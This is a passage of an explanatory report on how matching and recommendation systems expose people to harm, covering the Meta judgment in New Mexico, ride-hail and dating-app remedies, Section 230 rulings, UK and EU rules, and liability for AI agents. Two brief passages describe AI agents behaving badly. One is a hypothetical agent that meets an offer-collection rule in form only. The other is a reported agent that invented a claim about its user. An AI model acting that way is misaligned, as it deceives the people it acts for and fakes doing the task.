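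None of these multi-agent tests measures harm from the pairing itself. The closest work is a study of consent. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) asked online daters whether they would send an AI agent to talk to others and whether they would accept one from somebody else. A quarter wanted to send kinds of agent messages that they would not fully accept themselves. If an app paired people at random, the sender would use an agent and the recipient would engage with it in only 4 to 13 percent of cases. An app could avoid many unwanted approaches by asking both questions before its agents contacted anyone, but the answers would not reveal who is dangerous.

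## Preventing harmful matches: design changes and legal duties

When a test reveals a dangerous kind of match, a company can stop making such matches, hide the people most at risk, or change how its software chooses matches. Companies have published very little about how these changes affect assaults or fraud. Most available figures cover things that are easier to measure, such as unwanted messages or the cost of an advertisement.

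### Keeping adults and children apart

The simplest change is to forbid a kind of pair. The August 2026 judgment against Meta, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *State ex rel. Torrez v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), does this for users under 18 in that state. Instagram had about 195,000 users aged 13 to 17 there in March 2024. Paragraph 143 orders the following:

- Minors' Instagram accounts must be private by default, and minors' Facebook friends must by default be limited to other minors.
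- Meta may not recommend a minor's private account, and the account may appear in a search only under its exact username.
- Meta may not recommend any minor's account, private or public, to an adult who isn't already connected with it.
- Adults who aren't connected with a minor may not message them.
- Changing the default settings requires the consent of a parent or guardian, unless the minor is legally independent.

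The rule stops Instagram from recommending a teenager's private account to strangers, but also to people the teenager might want to know, such as a new classmate. Relatives can still look up the account.

The order forbids recommending minors to adults, but paragraph 143 does not expressly forbid Instagram from recommending adults to minors. Meta's 2022 audit measured the latter, finding that 1.4 million suspect accounts were suggested to teenagers in a day. If a teenager follows a suggested adult, Meta could argue that the two are now connected and that the adult may message the teenager.

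A ban on pairs also works only as well as the ages behind it. In the earlier example of how predicted follows produce Meta's figures, 7 of every 100 candidates were minors, and minors made up 27 percent of a groomer's recommendations. Suppose the ban removes every minor except the one in ten who registered as an adult. The groomer's pool then contains 0.7 minors for every 93 adults, and the minors' share of his recommendations is

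**0.7 × 20 ÷ (0.7 × 20 + 93 × 4) ≈ 3.6%**

At that rate, the number of minors recommended over three months would fall from 2 million to about 270,000. Those still exposed would be children who had lied about their age, and many of them would probably be very young.

The judge called age verification "the key" to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents, but ordered only what Meta had proposed, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". A US privacy law restricts collecting data from children under 13, which makes it hard to train software to recognise them. Users near 18 are easier to check because many have a driving licence or a history of purchases. When Meta suspects someone is a minor but can't estimate a precise age, it must now treat that person as a minor until they prove otherwise. When it removes a child under 13, it must also check the child's friends.

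Meta's staff predicted in 2020 that making teenagers' accounts private would lead to millions fewer unwanted interactions a day and a small loss of teenage users. Those are still the best figures on the effect of private accounts. Meta has since made the change, so it could compare its staff's predictions with what happened.

### Why the judge left content ranking alone

New Mexico also asked for changes to the algorithms that choose posts and videos. The judge agreed that these algorithms can draw teenagers into harmful loops, but refused to restrict them. He gave three main reasons. Changing which posts people see would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Meta's competitors use the same features, and an order against Meta alone could damage its business without fixing the problem across the industry. Finally, the state's requests were "vague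 and aspirational", so nobody could have measured whether Meta was complying.

The Associated Press's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the judge likened Meta's platforms to factories. Meta had suggested the comparison, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop polluting but not to stop producing. The judge treated posts and advertisements as the product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

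The third reason best justifies the line he draws, because whether Instagram has recommended a 14-year-old to an unconnected adult is a yes-or-no question, while there is no agreed measure of whether a feed is healthy. The second reason is weaker, since other platforms also suggest friends, and a ban on some suggestions puts Meta at a disadvantage too. The first depends on treating a suggested account as something other than content, although an account consists of a name, a photograph and posts that its owner supplied.

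Meta disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal, according to *Meta被新墨西哥州法院裁定支付5.67亿美元 称将提起上诉* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site 金融界. The orders last five years, but that period is paused during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The judge refused to appoint a safety monitor. Instead, Meta must report on its own compliance every June and December, and the state can return to court if it finds a breach.

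### Women drivers for women riders

Uber and Lyft let women ask for a woman driver, and let women drivers ask for women passengers. Neither company needs a risk score to do this. The main limit is the supply of women drivers, who make up only about a fifth of Uber's drivers in the US.

Suppose women and men each take 1,000 trips, and women drive 400 of the 2,000. Without the option to request a woman driver, women passengers get one on 200 of their trips. If they can request one, and do so for 300 trips and always get one, the other 100 trips by women drivers are spread over the remaining 1,700 trips.

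| Women's trips | Woman driver before | Woman driver after |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with a request | 60 | 300 |
| 700 without a request | 140 | 41 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 341 |

Women's trips with a male driver fall from 800 to 659 because women drivers now carry fewer men. But women who don't know about the option, or who are too drunk to use it, become more likely to get a male driver. Uber could reduce that effect by also favouring women drivers when it matches lone women leaving bars late at night.

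Male drivers sued both companies in California in November 2025, arguing that the feature costs them fares because of their sex. The claim is serious because California's highest court held in 1985 that cheaper prices for women at car washes and a nightclub broke the state's civil rights law. The companies have a better justification than the nightclub did, since the feature responds to a documented risk of assault. They could strengthen that justification by publishing how many assaults the feature prevents and how much income it costs men. They could also compensate male drivers with other trips, though this would not satisfy a man who objects in principle to being treated differently because of his sex.

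### Bans that follow a person

A ban does little if the banned person can open a new account, as Stephen Matthews did on Hinge. The New Mexico judgment requires Meta to disable every account of an adult found to have sexually exploited a child and to use its "most-advanced matching tools" to stop that adult from returning.

Companies can also share bans to help stop people removed from one service from moving to another. Since 2021, Uber and Lyft have exchanged the names of drivers removed for the most serious assaults, but this depends on each company reporting its bans. Technology companies share signs of child abuse through a programme called Lantern. Meta said that information it received from the storage company Mega during a pilot led it to remove more than 10,000 accounts, pages and profiles. This shows that the information was useful, but the figure does not measure how many children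 the removals protected.

When companies share a list of banned drivers, one company's mistake can spread to the others. Suppose that 90 of 100 banned drivers are guilty and 10 are innocent, and that half of each group would otherwise move to a rival. Sharing the list keeps 45 dangerous drivers from driving for the rival and also shuts 5 innocent ones out of the trade. Most passengers would accept this, but the 5 need a way to appeal, and the companies should share the evidence for each ban along with the driver's name. For weaker accusations, a company could share a warning so that the rival still employs the driver but doesn't match them with lone passengers at night.

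### Asking both people first

When an introduction needs both people's consent, asking one of them can identify the other before the other has agreed. If Facebook had asked one of the psychiatrist's patients whether he wanted to meet another patient, the question would already have revealed her name. The software therefore has to get consent in advance for kinds of introduction, such as using someone's phone contacts or suggesting them to friends of friends.

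When a match requires both people's consent, the default largely determines how many possible matches are lost. Suppose people choose independently. If 40 percent opt in, both people agree in only 16 percent of pairs. If everyone is included unless they object, and 10 percent do, 81 percent of pairs remain. A dating app can ask people to opt in because they have joined to meet strangers. A general social network that did the same would lose most of its suggestions, including many that people would have welcomed.

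People can lie to get consent, so asking for consent works better when combined with a ban that people can't evade. The software can then remove people whose profiles no user should have to judge.

### Showing overlooked people more often

Some remedies add introductions instead of removing them. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, predicted which profiles a user would like from what earlier users had liked. The company suspected that this gave people with darker skin or a non-Dutch background fewer chances to be seen, and it asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could correct the algorithm. In September 2023 the institute answered that Breeze was required to prevent the discrimination.

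A small difference in preferences can cause a large difference in exposure. Suppose users like 25 percent of majority profiles and 20 percent of minority ones, and a fifth of the candidates belong to the minority. If software shows each user the ten profiles with the highest predicted scores, all ten may be majority members, and the user will like 2.5 of them on average. Reserving two of the ten places for minority members lowers the average to 8 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.20 = 2.4. That is a 4 percent drop in likes, and it raises the minority's share of places from zero to a fifth, equal to its share of the candidates.

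Users can still decline any date under a rule that reserves places by ethnicity. The harder problem is that the app needs to know users' ethnicity to apply the rule, and European law tightly restricts the use of that information. Breeze could instead guarantee every user a minimum number of views, which wouldn't require ethnic data and would help unpopular people of all backgrounds. But this might not fully remove the gap between ethnic groups, and Breeze would still need some ethnic data to check.

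Meta had to make a similar correction to housing advertisements. In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused it of delivering them in a discriminatory way, and they settled the same day. Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the housing law. It also gave up a tool for finding people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers and built what it calls the Variance Reduction System. As an advertisement runs, this system adjusts Meta's bids to narrow the difference in sex and estimated race between the people who have seen it and those who could have. The agreement set a looser target for estimated race, which covered 81 percent of the larger advertisements, compared with 91.7 percent for sex.

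*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* found that the system reduces the gap but makes advertisers pay more for each person they reach, so a landlord with a fixed budget reaches fewer people. The settlement allows Meta to comply by showing an advertisement to fewer men without showing it to more women. The researchers tested an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the extra expense comes from Meta's method rather than from reducing the gap.

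The settlement put Meta under court supervision until June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended that period, the agreement no longer requires Meta to meet those targets, although the housing law still forbids discrimination. The targets never covered the job advertisements that earlier audits had found skewed.

### Making agents wait

An AI agent that accepts the first offer rewards fast sellers. A company can change this by making the agent collect offers for a fixed time, remove any sign of which came first, and then compare them. Uber does something similar when it pairs riders and drivers in batches. In the earlier example of three repair firms, waiting one minute was enough to get the best offer.

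That example is invented, and the published experiments have not measured how much a forced wait helps. Asking for more offers also creates unpaid work for the firms that lose and tells more firms about the customer. An agent can limit what firms learn by sending only the type of repair and the neighbourhood at first, then giving the address only to the chosen firm. For a repair, three or four quotes would probably give most of the benefit.

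A requirement to collect a minimum number of offers can also become a formality. An agent that has already settled on the first plumber can contact two more and ignore their offers. The company should test whether the agent ever chooses a later offer when it is clearly better.

### Does Section 230 cover an introduction?

Nearly all of these measures are cheaper for a company to postpone than to build, so companies have more reason to act soon if people harmed by a match can sue them. US courts disagree about whether to allow these lawsuits.

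| Case | What the plaintiffs said the system did | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Omegle, 2022 | Paired an 11-year-old with an adult man | Section 230 did not block the claims |
| Anderson v. TikTok, 2024 | Recommended a dangerous video to a ten-year-old | Section 230 did not block some claims |
| Grindr, 2025 | Matched a 15-year-old with four men | Section 230 blocked the claims |
| New Mexico v. Meta, August 2026 | Recommended children to predators, among other harms | Section 230 did not block the claim |
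| Doe v. Facebook, November 2026 | Connected sex traffickers with vulnerable people | Section 230 blocked that claim |
| Buffalo shooting, November 2026 | Helped to radicalise a murderer | Dismissed, partly because the link to the crime was too weak |

Judge Mosman reasoned that Omegle could have met its duty by changing only its design and warnings, without altering anything its users posted, according to internetcases' *Section 230 immunity did not protect Omegle in product liability lawsuit*. In a later ruling in *A.M. v. Omegle.com LLC*, he let five of A.M.'s six claims go forward. Within days of his first decision, a Texas judge reached the opposite result in a case about an adult who abused a minor through Snapchat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech’s Online Content Shield Dented by Product Liability Claims*. Part of the reason may be that Omegle chose which users to pair, while Snapchat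 is better known for carrying messages between people.

A 15-year-old who claimed to be 18 matched with four men on the dating app Grindr, met each of them, and said that all four raped him. The appeals court dismissed his case because his claims "necessarily implicate Grindr's role as a publisher of third-party content", according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Says Section 230 Preempts “Defective Design” Claims* (2025). His lawyers told the Supreme Court in their *Petition* (2025) that the lower courts "are a mess" on the scope of Section 230. The court declined to hear the case in October 2025, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won’t Review Grindr User’s Claims Of ‘Wrong’ Ruling* (2025).

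The Ninth Circuit went further on November 3, 2026, in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc*. A victim of sex trafficking argued that Instagram's recommendations had encouraged connections between traffickers and vulnerable people. The judges held that she could not avoid Section 230 by blaming the "connection algorithms" instead of the content those algorithms help people find. They also rejected her claims that Meta should have verified ages or warned users about trafficking in general. But they allowed her claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report trafficking, because Meta could improve its reporting tools without monitoring what people post.

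This ruling is the most direct recent one on whether Section 230 covers recommended connections, and it favours the platforms, though it is not a precedent. It could also help Meta in New Mexico, where courts use the Ninth Circuit's test for Section 230. The judge there found no binding authority on the point and relied on decisions from elsewhere.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling may be less help to Hinge. The court distinguished a general risk of crime from the risk in an earlier case, where a modelling website knew from an outside source that particular men were using it to find women to assault. Hinge had reports about a particular man, though they came through the app rather than from an outside source. A court in Colorado doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit in any case.

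### When the recommendation is the platform's own speech

Anderson v. TikTok offers plaintiffs another way around Section 230. TikTok's algorithm had promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who unintentionally hanged herself. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in 2024 that the algorithm's choices were TikTok's own expressive activity, and that Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's content. The court suggested that it might have ruled differently if the girl had searched for the video. The New Mexico orders similarly allow an adult to look for a particular child's account but prohibit Instagram from suggesting it.

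If choosing a video is a company's own speech, choosing a person probably is too. But the Anderson court acknowledged that its ruling conflicts with those of seven other federal appeals courts, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Roundup of Recent Section 230 Decisions Involving Sex Abuse or CSAM* (2025).

The argument may also help the companies, because the First Amendment protects a company's own speech. The Grindr plaintiff's *Reply Brief* (2025) argued that Section 230 does not protect the app's algorithms, whether they count as its conduct or its content. That may be right, but calling the algorithms content invites a First Amendment defence. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose limited that defence. It treated blocking speech as protected but recommending speech as unprotected, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The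 First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling.

### The Buffalo ruling and the missing link

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to prove that the system caused the harm. In 2022 a gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued social media companies for helping to radicalise him. New York's highest court dismissed the cases 4–3 on November 23, 2026 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*).

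The court dismissed the claims against Amazon, Discord, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230. It dismissed those against Meta, Google and Reddit on causation instead, holding that the murders were not "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed their platforms. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, points to a footnote that limits this reasoning to the case's unusual facts, in which the platforms allegedly harmed the gunman rather than the plaintiffs directly. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who joined the majority, stressed how carefully the gunman had planned the attack. She also wrote that the plaintiffs themselves treated racist content as a necessary link.

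The ruling therefore leaves more room for cases about matching than its result suggests. A platform that recommends a child to a groomer connects the victim with the attacker directly, and the resulting harm is easier to foresee. The attacker still chooses to commit the crime, so a company can argue that his choice broke the chain of causation. That argument is weak if the company had already received reports about him, but much stronger if it had no warning.

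### The case for protecting recommendations

Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) defends the broad reading of the law. A service with millions of users has to choose whom to show first, and even an alphabetical list favours some people over others. If every choice could lead to a lawsuit, the safest policy would be to stop suggesting anyone who looks risky, which could include gay teenagers looking for friends, former prisoners and people who discuss drug use. The New Mexico judge himself found that social media helps marginalised people find communities they may lack offline.

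The digital rights group EFF, which supported Grindr in court, argues that without strong legal protection, dating apps would have more reason to censor people, and that victims can hold the perpetrators accountable. Three of the four men in the Grindr case were convicted, according to CBS News. But prosecution comes after the harm and gives an app no reason to stop making similar matches. CBS News also reports that Supreme Court justices Neil Gorsuch and Clarence Thomas have warned that companies use Section 230 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

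The cost of being sued matters too, even for a company that would win. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *section 230* coverage, argues that the law's main value was ending bad cases as early as possible. Unlike Meta, a small forum for people with a rare illness probably can't afford years of litigation.

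These objections are strongest against broad duties to make recommendations safe, because a cautious company can satisfy a vague duty only by recommending less. They are much weaker against a rule like New Mexico's, which covers one kind of suggestion and leaves both people free to post, search and join groups. The ban on messages from unconnected adults is more restrictive, since it also stops a youth worker from messaging a teenager who has posted about running away. Age checks raise a further problem. Goldman doubts that the law can separate minors from adult conversations at all, citing a Supreme Court decision from the 1990s. That objection has been weaker since 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for pornography, but the court did not consider friend suggestions.

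### Duties in Britain and the European Union

British and European regulators can act before anyone is harmed, and they don't have to overcome Section 230. Ofcom's rule against suggesting children's accounts is part of its code on illegal content, in force since March 2025. The rule covers "network expansion prompts", Ofcom's term for suggestions to connect with other users. By default, services should not show these prompts to children either. The rule therefore covers suggestions made to children as well as suggestions of their accounts, which closes the gap in the New Mexico order.

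The British code is weaker in that it lets a child switch the default off after seeing information about the risks, while a teenager in New Mexico needs a parent's consent. A company may also ignore the code if it can show that it meets its legal duties in another way. Ofcom can fine a company that fails to meet those duties up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

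Ofcom's first fines under the law, in late 2025, were for missing age checks on sites with sexual material and for failing to answer its requests for information. None concerned friend suggestions. Ofcom could test this rule more easily than most by opening accounts with a child's age and checking what the service suggests.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission recommends private accounts by default and says that nobody should be able to add a child to a group without the child's explicit consent. It also advises platforms to rely more on what children say they want to see and less on tracking their behaviour. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has met the duty, and it can fine the largest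 platforms up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

In May 2024 the Commission opened a formal case against Meta that covers, among other things, default privacy settings for minors. In October 2025 it asked Snapchat, YouTube, Apple and Google how they protect children. By the end of that year it had not fined any platform for failing to protect minors. At that point, both regulators had rules that cover harmful introductions but had not yet imposed a penalty under them.

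### Who answers for an agent's introduction

Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to find a plumber. The agent picks one from an online marketplace, sends him her address and agrees on a price. He robs her, and it turns out that the marketplace had two complaints about him, which the agent did not request.

The contract probably binds her to pay the plumber's fee, because nearly every US state has adopted a model law under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. That law doesn't determine who should pay for the robbery.

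The marketplace would probably invoke Section 230, since the plumber wrote his own profile. The company behind the agent has a weaker claim to that protection when the agent writes the content itself. In Anthropic's experimental market, an agent made up a claim that its user had just moved house. No one else provided that information, so it is hard to see the company as only publishing someone else's content. An agent that only passes on a list of plumbers looks more like a search engine.

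A new EU directive on defective products will give some victims a clearer route to compensation. It covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and allows claims for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability on the grounds that a third party, such as the plumber, helped to cause the damage. The woman would still have to show that the agent was defective, and a court may decide that an occasional bad choice doesn't make an agent defective.

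Responsibility should depend on who could have prevented the match. The AI company decides whether its agent looks for complaints and how many offers it compares. The marketplace decides whether agents can see those complaints. The user is responsible for her instructions, such as telling the agent to ignore reviews and take the cheapest offer, but not for missing a warning the agent never showed her. To apply this standard, a court would need a record of which plumbers the agent considered and what information it had about each. The AI company could keep that record for a limited time without keeping the rest of the user's messages.

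Some people harmed by an agent's introduction have never used an agent. The model whose photos appeared on MoltMatch had not joined the site or accepted any terms, so neither the site nor the agent's maker can argue that she agreed to the risk.
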